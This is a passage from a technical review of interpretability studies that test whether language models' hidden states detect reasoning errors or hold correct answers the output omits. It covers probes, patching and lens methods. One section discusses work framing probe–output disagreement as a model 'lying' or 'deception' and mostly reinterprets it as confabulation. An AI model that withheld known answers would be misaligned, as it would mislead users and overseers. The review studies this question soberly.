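| WikiQA | Long sentences | 0.934 | 0.868 | 0.678 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 0.891 | 0.885 | 0.873 |
| SciQ | Short phrases | 0.937 | 0.897 | 0.949 |

The predictor does much better than token probability on the two datasets with long answers. On CommonsenseQA the difference is small, and on SciQ token probability is slightly better. Results for two other LLaMA models follow the same pattern, with token probability also marginally ahead on CommonsenseQA with LLaMA-3-8B. This is consistent with the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways, which affects whole sentences much more than short phrases.

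The question sets also partly explain the two large gaps. TruthfulQA collects questions that invite popular misconceptions, so its wrong answers are often things people write, and a model trained on human text will tend to assign them high probability. In WikiQA, the wrong answers are sentences from Wikipedia that don't answer the question. Most are presumably true, so the predictor's 0.934 there measures whether a sentence answers the question more than whether it is true.

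The last-layer column matters for the claim that the model's output leaves out information in its hidden states. On TruthfulQA, token probability scores 0.480, while a predictor trained on the final layer alone scores 0.881. Using heads from across the network adds only 0.026. Most of the advantage over token probability is therefore available in the final layer, just before the model computes its output. Some of the advantage must also come from training the predictor on labelled answers.

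None of these questions involves a reasoning chain. In the version of the paper published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, Chen and colleagues say they thought a comparison on intermediate steps would be less persuasive. But their main claim is about intermediate steps, and for those they report the best heads' 85% accuracy but no comparable figure for token probability. Token probability might have done quite well, since LLaMA-2 would probably have given many of GPT-4o's errors a low probability.

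### Using the predictor to choose steps

The more direct evidence about chains comes from a search in which the predictor helps choose each step. At every point, the model proposes three candidate next steps, which it finds by beam search. Each candidate $C$ gets a score:

$$\text{Score}(C) = \lambda \, \beta(C) + (1 - \lambda) \, \bar{P}(C)$$

The term $\beta(C)$ is the predictor's confidence, and $\bar{P}(C)$ is the candidate's probability per token. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which weights the two equally. A candidate with a probability of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.40 scores 0.65. Another with a probability of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.70 scores 0.75, so the search chooses it despite its lower probability. The search adds the chosen candidate to the chain and repeats until it reaches an answer. It can choose a correct step only if the model generates one as a candidate.

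The researchers tested the search on GSM8K, StrategyQA, SVAMP (more word problems), BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and Boolean expressions. The table gives average accuracy across the five datasets, in percent. "Grading model" means a search guided by a process reward model, a separate language model trained to score reasoning steps. The last row is for a 7B model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

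| Model | One chain | Vote over three chains | Search with grading model | Search with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 49.6 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 57.2 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 58.7 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 68.2 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 75.3 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 77.6 |

The search beats a single chain by an average of 1.5 to 3.7 points and voting (self-consistency) by 0.6 to 1.5 points, but on several benchmarks it does not beat voting. Voting is slightly better on Boolean expressions with the 7B model (70.4% against 70.0%) and the 13B model (70.0% against 68.8%). It is also ahead on GSM8K and StrategyQA with both the 70B model (59.0% against 58.3% on GSM8K) and the distilled model.

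Voting gains slightly more than the search in two of the cases where the search improves most on a single chain. In those cases, the search gains 7.6 points with the 7B model on Boolean expressions and 6.0 points with the 70B model on GSM8K. Voting used only three chains, which take roughly as much compute as the search's three candidates per step. The comparison is therefore fair on compute, but it shows little about how the search would compare with voting over the dozens or hundreds of chains that other researchers use.

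The figure for the distilled model is uncertain too. The main text of the 2025 version reports 84.0% accuracy on GSM8K, but an appendix reports 79.6%. With the lower number, the average falls from 77.6% to 76.8%, which is about the same as voting's average and below the grading model's. On a larger distilled model, with 14 billion parameters, the search averaged 83.7%, compared with 83.5% for a single chain.

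To check whether the predictor was helping, Chen and colleagues also chose among the three candidates at random. The 13B model then got 51.6% on SVAMP, compared with 55.7% for the full search and 53.7% for a single chain. But random choice discards the token probability along with the predictor, so a cleaner test of what the predictor adds would be to set $\lambda$ to 0, which makes the search use probability alone. The differences are also small, since two points on SVAMP's 300 test problems is six problems.

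Chen and colleagues tried two extensions. When they let LLaMA-2 7B reconsider any step with a confidence below 0.5, its average rose from 53.3% to 53.7%. They also applied the search to models that reason about images. This raised the average from 34.9% to 40.0% for LLaVA-7B, but only from 65.2% to 65.6% for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Wrong steps by another author

The correct steps used to train the predictor came from existing solutions and the incorrect ones from GPT-4o; LLaMA-2 wrote none of them. A probe could therefore do well by telling the two sources apart, without any information about correctness.

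Hidden states carry information about who wrote a text. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes can separate AI-written from human-written text, mostly by features of wording and style that are also present in the text itself. When the researchers shuffled the authorship labels, the probes fell to chance, so memorized training texts can't explain the result. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), a method based on the final hidden state distinguished a Qwen model's own texts from ChatGPT's with 94% accuracy, but from Llama's with only 66%.

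Those experiments used longer texts, and a single reasoning step has less room for stylistic cues. GPT-4o was also editing a sentence it had been given, which probably preserved much of the original wording. It is therefore hard to guess how much authorship helped the predictor, but a simple control could measure this by having GPT-4o also rewrite the correct steps into other correct steps. Both groups would then have the same author, so a predictor that still separated them would have to use something other than authorship.

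An example from Chen and colleagues offers some evidence that probes can detect whether an answer is correct. The question was what bears wear when they fight, and the correct answer was that thick fur protects them. The probes gave a paraphrase of this answer nearly the same scores as the original, but gave quite different scores to the answer that bears use "hard armor". So the probes don't react to every change of wording. But the wrong answer is also a strange sentence, and a probe for strange sentences would give the same result.

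Even when the same author writes both the correct and incorrect steps, deliberate errors may not represent the mistakes a model makes unprompted. A model's own mistakes are steps to which it assigned enough probability to generate them, and these are the cases where hidden states and token probabilities could disagree. An error that someone else inserts may simply clash with the preceding text. Goel and colleagues detected their planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, well above most results for unprompted mistakes.

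The search offers some evidence against the authorship explanation. The same model writes all three candidates, so a probe that could only recognize GPT-4o's style would not help choose between them. The search does improve on a single chain, so the predictor probably picks up something relevant to correctness. But the improvement is modest, as one would expect if part of the predictor's skill on the training data came from cues that the model's own steps lack.

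### Steps the model wrote itself

The largest test on a model's own steps is *ReProbe*, by Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues. They had Qwen3-8B, with its long thinking mode switched off, write three chains for each of 10,800 mathematics problems. A judge that could see the reference answer then labelled every step as correct or incorrect. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 in one version and Qwen3-8B itself in another. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps. It agreed with human labels on 95% of steps in one check and about 90% in another.

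This probe is much more powerful than a linear one. It takes the hidden states of all layers at every token of the step, passes them through a small transformer, averages the output over the step and classifies the average. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, which is small for a language model but far more than the 5,120 weights of the predictor from attention heads. It could therefore do some of the checking itself.

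The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that are flagged. The area is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of steps that are wrong, so the baseline differs between benchmarks. The table compares the probe trained on Qwen's own labels with the simple token-probability score that had the best average.

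| Benchmark | Guessing | Token probability | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.061 | 0.106 | 0.673 |
| MATH | 0.173 | 0.221 | 0.558 |
| ProofNet (proofs) | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.264 |
| Trip planning | 0.524 | 0.578 | 0.799 |
| StrategyQA | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.381 |
| ScienceQA | 0.125 | 0.259 | 0.553 |
| Average of all eight | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.604 |

The gap is wide on nearly every benchmark, and differences in authorship can't explain it because Qwen wrote all the steps. The probe was trained only on mathematics, so its results on planning and general knowledge can't come from quirks of those question sets.

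Training may explain much of the gap, though. Another version of the probe used no hidden states, only attention weights and the output scores of the most likely tokens, and still averaged 0.559. Attention weights are internal too, so this version does not test the output alone, but its result suggests that comparing a trained probe with an untrained probability score greatly exaggerates what the hidden states contribute. A fairer comparison would train a classifier of the same size on the token probabilities.

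Detecting an error also does not require access to the model that made it. The best process reward model, a separate 7B model that reads only the text, averaged 0.565 and was slightly better than the probe on mathematics. The probe's input comes from hidden states that Qwen computed over the whole step, including the error. Its success may show only that Qwen's processing of a finished step reveals a mistake, which is a weaker claim than that Qwen detected the mistake while making it.

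The probe also works on reasoning in thinking mode, where the researchers treated each sentence as a step. On Qwen3-1.7B it averaged 0.447, compared with 0.427 for the best grading model. On Qwen3-32B it averaged 0.585, below the best grading model's 0.613.

A second study found almost nothing with simpler probes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, had Llama 3.1 8B write chains for Boolean expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K. A program checked the steps in the first two tasks. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model judged them and the researchers reviewed many of its labels by hand. These are AUROCs, so guessing scores 0.5:

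| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average hidden state | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| Highest token probability | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Energy of the output scores | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Classifier on the computational graph | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

On the two artificial tasks, the linear probe did worse than token probability, and replacing it with a small neural network hardly helped. The surprising result came from the energy score, $-\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, which is computed from the same raw scores $z_v$ that softmax turns into probabilities. Adding 10 to every raw score would lower the energy by 10 but leave the probabilities unchanged. So on arithmetic, the readout's raw scores contain information about errors that softmax removes.

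For the last row, Zhao and colleagues replaced each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a trained substitute that approximates the block's computation with only a few features active at a time. For each step, they built a graph of how strongly these features influenced one another and the output, then trained a classifier on summary statistics of the graphs. Those statistics include the output's probability and entropy, so the comparison isn't purely between internal and external information.

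The graph classifier shows that the network's internal computation can reveal errors that a plain probe misses. But its performance depends heavily on the task. When trained on arithmetic, it scored only 0.570 on GSM8K. Even when trained on GSM8K, it would have to flag about 80% of the correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. On GSM8K, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.673 for the probe on Qwen and 0.080 for the linear probe on Llama. The models, judges and amounts of training data all differ, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. The probe designs offer one plausible explanation. Averaging the raw hidden states over a step can obscure the one token where the error lies, while the larger probe processes each token in context before it averages.

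Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B word problems that require only addition and had it write each calculation in a fixed format, such as <123+456=579>. Their probes used only the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model had written the result, so no averaging was needed. In the last layers, the probes were 80% to 90% accurate at predicting whether the result's first digit would be correct, on data where about half the steps were wrong. Probes trained only on bare three-digit sums did nearly as well on these chains, at around 85%.

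This is the cleanest evidence that a model's hidden states can signal a mistake in advance, because the model has not yet written the wrong result, but the evidence is very narrow. The test set had about 137 steps, so an accuracy of 85% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The researchers compared their probes only with always guessing the more common label, so it is unclear whether a low probability for the digit would have predicted mistakes equally well. Some of a probe's accuracy could also come from recognizing which sums are hard.

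Finding the decisive mistake is even harder in the long chains that reasoning models produce. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step after which Qwen3 almost never recovers, which may not be the first incorrect step. None of their individual probes located it more accurately than a rule that picks a late step based only on the chain's length.

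## Is the right answer present inside when the model writes a wrong one?

Spotting an error is easier than knowing the right answer. For the milk chain, the probe's error score of 0.932 is a good reason to distrust 7800, but it doesn't indicate that the answer is 1820. Some researchers make the stronger claim that the hidden states contain the correct answer while the model writes a wrong one. On short factual questions, probes can sometimes pick out a right answer that the model almost never gives. For reasoning chains, the evidence is weaker, and the most striking result probably has a more ordinary explanation.

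### Two possible answers, or many

The idea grew out of work on single statements. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues searched, without using labels, for a direction in the hidden states that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. This direction was slightly more accurate on yes-or-no questions than the model's own output. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on statements labelled true or false.

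That title suggests that the model has the truth and withholds it. Later in 2023, Liu and colleagues used the word "deception" for cases where the probe and the output confidently contradicted each other. They found that these cases were mostly rare. In the cases they called "confabulation", the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, but the probe was only uncertain. In other cases, the probe was reliable on some questions and the output on others.

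They also took a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's own. On science questions, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, chose the right answer 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and the average of the two 90.5%. Averaging shouldn't help if the output is only a degraded copy of what the probe reads, so the output must carry some information that this probe misses. On a set of true-or-false claims, the average scored 71.3%, barely above the probe's 71.0%, but there the model's own answers were close to chance, at 50.4%.

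These early studies all used questions with two possible answers, so knowing that one is wrong is the same as knowing that the other is right. If an open question asks for a town in Wales, ruling out one town leaves all the others.

### Thirty answers to one question

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues also worked with open questions. They first looked for the best place to read the hidden states. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most earlier researchers would have probed the last token of the sentence. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the tokens of "Hartford", which they located with the help of a second language model.

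For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematical word problems. The strongest output-based measure in the main comparison, the lowest raw score among the answer's tokens, reached 0.75 and 0.71 on the same two tasks.

A probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, still scored 0.76 on TriviaQA. Since there was no answer yet, the probe could only be picking up how hard the question was for the model. A stricter test is to compare different answers to the same question.

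Orgad and colleagues did this by sampling 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and selecting the one with the highest probe score. The table compares that choice with the most common of the 30 answers. Winobias is a test of gender bias in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

| Accuracy (%), most common answer → probe's choice | TriviaQA | Word problems | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
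| Mistral 7B | 65 → 62 | 49 → 60 | 62 → 83 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 67 → 71 | 57 → 70 | 77 → 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68 → 68 | 62 → 70 | 66 → 84 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71 → 73 | 91 → 91 | 76 → 83 |

The probe's choice was better in nine of the twelve cases, but on TriviaQA the gains were small or absent. The biggest gains were on Winobias, which again offers only two answers. The probes were also trained on labelled answers from the same task, and they do poorly on tasks unlike it.

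The averages don't show that choosing answers with the probe helps on questions the model usually gets wrong and hurts on questions it usually gets right. For example, one TriviaQA question asks which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once, but the probe picked Blaenavon. Across all TriviaQA questions where this model repeated one wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random pick. (The most common answer scores zero on these questions, but only because of how the researchers defined the group.) On questions where the model was usually right, the probe chose correctly 89% of the time, while the most common answer was right 99% of the time.

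Someone who could tell the two kinds of question apart would use the probe on the first kind and a vote on the second. Orgad and colleagues used the answer key to sort the questions. They also trained a separate probe to recognize questions on which a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, but its AUROC on TriviaQA was only 0.59 to 0.67, depending on the model. They present the procedure as a diagnostic tool, not as a way to reduce errors.

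Still, question difficulty doesn't easily explain the Blaenavon result, since all 30 answers are to the same question. Something in the hidden states must often distinguish the right answer from a wrong one that the model strongly prefers.

### A measure of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this kind of finding into a quantity. For one question, they collect a set of candidate answers and pair every right one with every wrong one. A scoring method $S$ then gets credit for each pair in which the right answer has the higher score:

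$$K(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[ S(a) > S(\tilde{a}) \right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is the right answer in a pair and $\tilde{a}$ is the wrong one. The bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so $K$ is the share of pairs ranked correctly. Apart from ties, $K$ is the AUROC for a single question. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which $K$ for a score based on hidden states exceeds $K$ for the best score based on the model's output probabilities.

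Suppose a question has five candidate answers, two of them right because they are different wordings of the same name:

| Answer | Probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer A | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Right answer, first wording | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Right answer, second wording | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Wrong answer C | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. Token probability ranks the first correct wording above B and C, and the second above only C, so three pairs are in the right order and $K$ is 0.50. The probe orders every pair correctly except one, where it ranks A above the second wording, so its $K$ is 0.83. The hidden knowledge is the difference, 0.33, which is 67% of the $K$ from probability. Gekhman and colleagues report relative gaps, so a gap of 40% could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.70.

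The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The answers are hard to guess, and each question has only one correct answer. For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had a larger language model grade them, and added the correct answer from the dataset if the tested model had never produced it.

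The researchers used three scores to represent the output. The first two were the answer's sequence probability and its probability per token. For the third, P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of the reply "correct". The probe was a linear classifier on one layer's hidden state, computed over the question and the proposed answer.

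In all twelve combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average $K$ than any of the three output scores. The relative gap averaged 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. The mean of these is the 40% that the paper reports as its main result. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B and 200 answers per question, the gap was 12.5%.

P(True) was always the best of the three output scores, and it explains Llama's small gap. Asking Llama whether an answer is right recovers much of what its answer probabilities miss. For Llama, at least, most of the difference is between producing an answer and judging one, and it can be measured without the hidden states.

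One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, or more exactly Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two right and four wrong candidates formed eight right-wrong pairs. Sequence probability ranked three of these correctly, probability per token two, and P(True) five. The probe ranked all eight correctly, though it scored "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group" (0.080 against 0.065). Its highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so as an error detector with a cutoff of 0.5 it would have rejected all six answers, including the two correct ones.

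The true gaps could be larger or smaller than the ones Gekhman and colleagues measured. They describe their gaps as a lower bound because a better probe might rank more pairs correctly. But a better score based on token probabilities might do the same, which would narrow the gaps. Their definition compares the probe with the best possible score of this kind, and they tried three, none of them trained and one dependent on the wording of a prompt.

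### Answers the model never gives

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. On 7.2% of all questions, the probe did this and the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.01, so its absence from the sample was not just chance.

Luck can explain only a few of these cases. The grading totals for the marriage questions imply that the models gave well over a hundred different answers per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first.

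Another worry is that the added answers came from Wikidata, a public database, while the wrong answers came from the model. The probe's training data had a similar imbalance, since its right answers matched the database wording exactly and its wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature. A probe might therefore learn to prefer names that look like database entries. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test for this directly, but they did train classifiers on the words of the questions and answers alone. These classifiers fit the training data almost perfectly but scored about 50%, which is chance, on test data with one right and one wrong answer per question. This is decent evidence against a shortcut based on individual words.

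In the same test the probe scored 64%. That is clearly better than chance, but far from a reliable guide to which of two answers is right. Its modest accuracy also shows up when the probe has to choose a single answer from the 1,000 samples. These are averages for the three smaller models:

| How the answer is chosen | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no sampling | 21.2 |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0 |
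| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added to the list | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the 1,000 samples | 44.3 |

The probe gains 2.5 points over greedy decoding and 1.4 points over picking the most probable sample. Adding the right answer to the samples brings another 8.3 points, which Gekhman and colleagues regard as potential that current sampling methods can't reach. The last row covers a larger share, about a fifth of the questions, where the model produced a right answer somewhere in its 1,000 samples but the probe chose a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were lucky guesses, in which case the probe would have had nothing to recognize.

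Neither experiment establishes whether the right answer was active in the hidden states when the model wrote the wrong one. The probe scores hidden states that the model computes after someone puts "Volvo Buses" into the text, not those it computed while writing "BMW". This tests recognition, and people can also recognize names they can't recall. The results are still good evidence that the model's weights store something about the fact.

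### How much is already in the output?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is available in the output to anyone who reads it properly. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the premises of a logical argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

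The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on argument structures the probe hadn't been trained on. At first sight, the model appears to have represented the right answer internally even when it wrote the wrong one.

Villuri and colleagues then subtracted the model's raw score for NO from its raw score for YES. This margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. It was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for every conclusion, valid or invalid. If a valid conclusion gets a margin of 5 and an invalid one a margin of 3, the model writes YES both times, even though the valid one has the larger margin. Subtracting 4 from each margin would make both answers correct. The researchers estimated such a correction from other argument structures,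 and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

In the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the margin had an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe added only 0.008, so very little was hidden from the larger model's output on this task.

This is a good objection to studies that compare a probe with the answers a model writes. It is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, who compared rankings with rankings, because subtracting a constant from every score leaves $K$ unchanged. Their probe also beat P(True), which is essentially the same measurement as the margin between YES and NO. The results may differ because of the subject matter. The premises of a logic problem contain everything the model needs, but the model has to recall the maker of a bus from memory.

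Villuri and colleagues also found a case where the probe still clearly outperformed the margin. The model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether a proposed final position was correct. For paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. For longer paths, both were close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.58. So the hidden states seem to add the most information when the model has worked out part of the answer, and they can't supply a result it never computed.

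### Two digits at one equals sign

The addition experiments of Sun and colleagues avoid the problem of recognition because the prompt doesn't include the right answer. At the equals sign, one probe predicted the first digit that Gemma 2 2B was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the true sum, each with over 90% accuracy.

The model was wrong on about half of these sums, so even if the second probe was right every time the model was, it must also have been right on more than 80% of the sums the model got wrong. If the true sum begins with 6 and Gemma is about to write 7, the first probe usually predicts 7 and the second 6 from the same hidden state.

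A probe might recover the right answer from the hidden state even if the model never worked it out. The two numbers to be added are in the text, and the hidden state might carry both of them, so the probe could learn to do the addition itself. Its success would then not be evidence of what the model had worked out.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a probe could do the addition itself, using layer 5 of the model's 26 layers. Probes with one hidden layer could read the individual digits of both numbers there with 88% to 100% accuracy. If such a probe could add them, it should also have predicted the true sum at layer 5, but it did not. The true digit became readable only much later in the network, where the model's own answer also forms. The probe therefore seems to need something that the model computes in between.

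This argument rules out the probe doing all of the addition, but the probe could still be doing part of it. By the later layers, the model may have put the two numbers into a form that makes the last part of the addition easy. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the hidden state holds "partial, noisy information about the result", which the probe refines and the model's readout doesn't fully use. They reject the idea that the probe finds a clean copy of the right answer.

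A simpler possibility is that the right digit was the model's second choice. Gemma got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, or about 1%, and the researchers had to collect such errors to balance their data. If the model split its probability between the correct 6 and an incorrect 7 in these unusual cases, its output probabilities already contained evidence of the right digit. Sun and colleagues don't report how often this happened. It would be the first thing to check, because the hidden state that helps the probe predict 6 may also give 6 a high token probability.

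The result partly carries over to reasoning chains. On word problems with steps in a fixed format, probes for the true digit were 80% to 90% accurate in the best layers. In chains that the model wrote in its own format, the best probe trained on bare sums predicted the model's digit 87% of the time and the true digit 69% of the time. Half the steps in this test were correct, so a probe that only read the model's upcoming digit would match the true digit about half the time. At 69%, the probe found the true digit in at least 38% of the wrong steps, which is well short of its performance on bare sums.

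All of this concerns one digit of one addition. In the milk chain, the model instead goes wrong by choosing to multiply by 30. The addition probes give no reason to think that 7 or 1820 was present inside the model at that point.

The researchers also tried to get the model to use the information. They ran an error probe over 685 steps from the word problems, and it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, they added a short message, such as "That step looks suspicious", and had the model recalculate the result. The best two of five messages fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%). With four of the five messages, all 22 correct steps stayed correct.

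Fixing 21 errors without breaking anything is useful, if modest, but it is surprisingly few if the right answer was available inside the model. The model normally gets about 94% of results right when it writes a step of this kind in the requested format. Here it tried again after a warning that its first result was wrong, and still failed on nearly nine out of ten. This suggests that asking the model again doesn't easily get it to use whatever the probe reads from the hidden state.

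### Moving a hidden state into another run

Probing a hidden state can't show what the model would do with the information in it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) used activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes.

The researchers ran the model twice on each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. In the first run, the model reasoned step by step, and they saved its hidden states. In the second, the prompt asked for only the final number. At one layer, they replaced the hidden state of the second prompt's last token with the hidden state of one token from the first run's written reasoning. The model then continued as usual for up to 400 tokens.

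Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when it wrote a chain and 8.7% when it answered directly. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried patches using every token of the chain at about half the layers. At least one of these patches led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen2.5-7B.

For 205 of the 211 problems that Llama got wrong with a written chain, at least one patch produced the right answer. The paper's title states the natural conclusion, that the hidden states of the failed chains contained the solution.

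But "at least one" is an easy standard to meet with so many attempts. In a follow-up test on 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded, or 650 per problem. Since roughly a quarter of all patches work, there must have been about 2,400 attempts per problem. A method that succeeds once in 500 tries would succeed at least once in 2,400 independent tries more than 99% of the time. Patches from neighbouring tokens and layers are far from independent, so this calculation overstates the effect, but a single success among so many attempts is still weak evidence.

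Ordinary sampling also scores higher when one correct answer among many attempts is enough. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the factual questions correctly, and at least one of 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3%. That difference doesn't show that the right answer was hidden inside the first one. Mehrafarin and colleagues didn't run the proper comparison for the 99.5%, which would be to have Llama write 2,400 chains for each problem and count how often at least one is right. The 8-billion-parameter model already solves 84.6% of the problems on its first attempt, so it would probably solve nearly all of them at least once.

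A fairer measure is the share of patches that lead to a right answer. In failed chains, this share averaged 12.6%, with a median of 8.1%. A correct chain had a higher share than a failed one in 82% of comparisons. States that lead to a right answer are therefore much scarcer in failed chains, and anyone hoping to use them would have to find them without already knowing the answer.

### What do the patches carry?

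Mehrafarin and colleagues checked whether any disturbance would also produce the right answer. They replaced each of the 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length, and 20.7% of these still led to the right answer. Vectors partly aligned with the original (a cosine similarity of 0.5) did so 67% of the time.

The direction of the patched state matters, since most of the successes disappear when it is random. But 20.7% is high for a vector with no content. It amounts to about 135 successes per problem on average, although they may be concentrated on the easier problems. The researchers left out the patches that had failed because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance, but the 99.5% figure includes any such chance successes. Random vectors could solve most of the problems at least once, but the actual number is unknown.

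A random vector most likely helps the model do arithmetic by stopping it from answering directly. The prompt asks for the number alone, and Llama is bad at answering that way. It is good at working step by step, and if the vector makes it start writing out steps, it can still solve the problem because the question remains in its context.

The outputs after patching support this explanation. After a patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning, 51.8% when it wrote only equations, and 10.8% when it answered straight away, barely above the 8.7% without a patch. If the hidden state had contained the answer, patching should have helped most when the model answered straight away.

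The positions of the useful tokens suggest the same thing. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked best (33.6%) and those from the last quarter worst (22.0%), although the model has calculated very little in the first quarter. Patches of states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for states from the results of calculations. When the model was allowed a long response, a patch using one well-chosen early position and layer was enough to solve 80% of the problems, close to the 84.6% that Llama reaches when the prompt simply asks for steps. Such an early state may carry little more than the instruction to reason.

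In one of the paper's examples of a recovery, the problem asks how many fruits George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. In the original chain, the model calculated 145% of 200 as 29. After the researchers patched in a hidden state from the word "find", the model wrote a new chain, in which it calculated 45% of 200 as 90, added this to 200 to get 290 pears, and reached the correct total of 490 fruits. Because the model worked through the problem again, it could have reached this answer even if neither 490 nor 290 was in the hidden state that the researchers moved.

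Some evidence suggests that patches can carry an answer. Among immediate answers, the success rate rose to 15.3% for patches from the last quarter of the chain. But by then the model has often written the answer out, and most of those chains were correct, so this is weak evidence about failed ones. The paper gives one example of a failed chain whose patch led straight to the right answer. The problem is to find how much James spends on birthday candles for his two sons. The patched model correctly wrote "12", but that number is also in the question, as the older son's age.

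A stricter experiment would move the state into a prompt that doesn't contain the question. The model then couldn't solve the question again, so a right answer would have to come from the patched state.

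## In which layers does the signal lie?

The signal may be strongest in the middle layers, strongest at the very end, or about equally strong over much of the network, depending on the model, the task and the method. One popular explanation for the gap between a model's hidden states and its output is that the middle layers encode the right answer and the late layers then distort it. This idea comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 and fits some of them fairly well, but later results are more mixed.

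### Two ways to read a layer

Every layer's hidden state has the same length, so a researcher can apply the model's readout to any of them, not just the last. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced this trick in 2020 as the "logit lens" (logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities). At layer $l$ it gives

$$p^{(l)}(v) = \text{softmax}\left( W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(h^{(l)}) \right)_v$$

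Here $W_U$ is the readout's fixed matrix, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step just before it. The top-ranked token is the one the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens can mislead because the layers it skips also contribute to the prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens favours some words and neglects others. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word probabilities were 4 to 5 bits away from the final layer's. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

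Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates each hidden state before applying the readout:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

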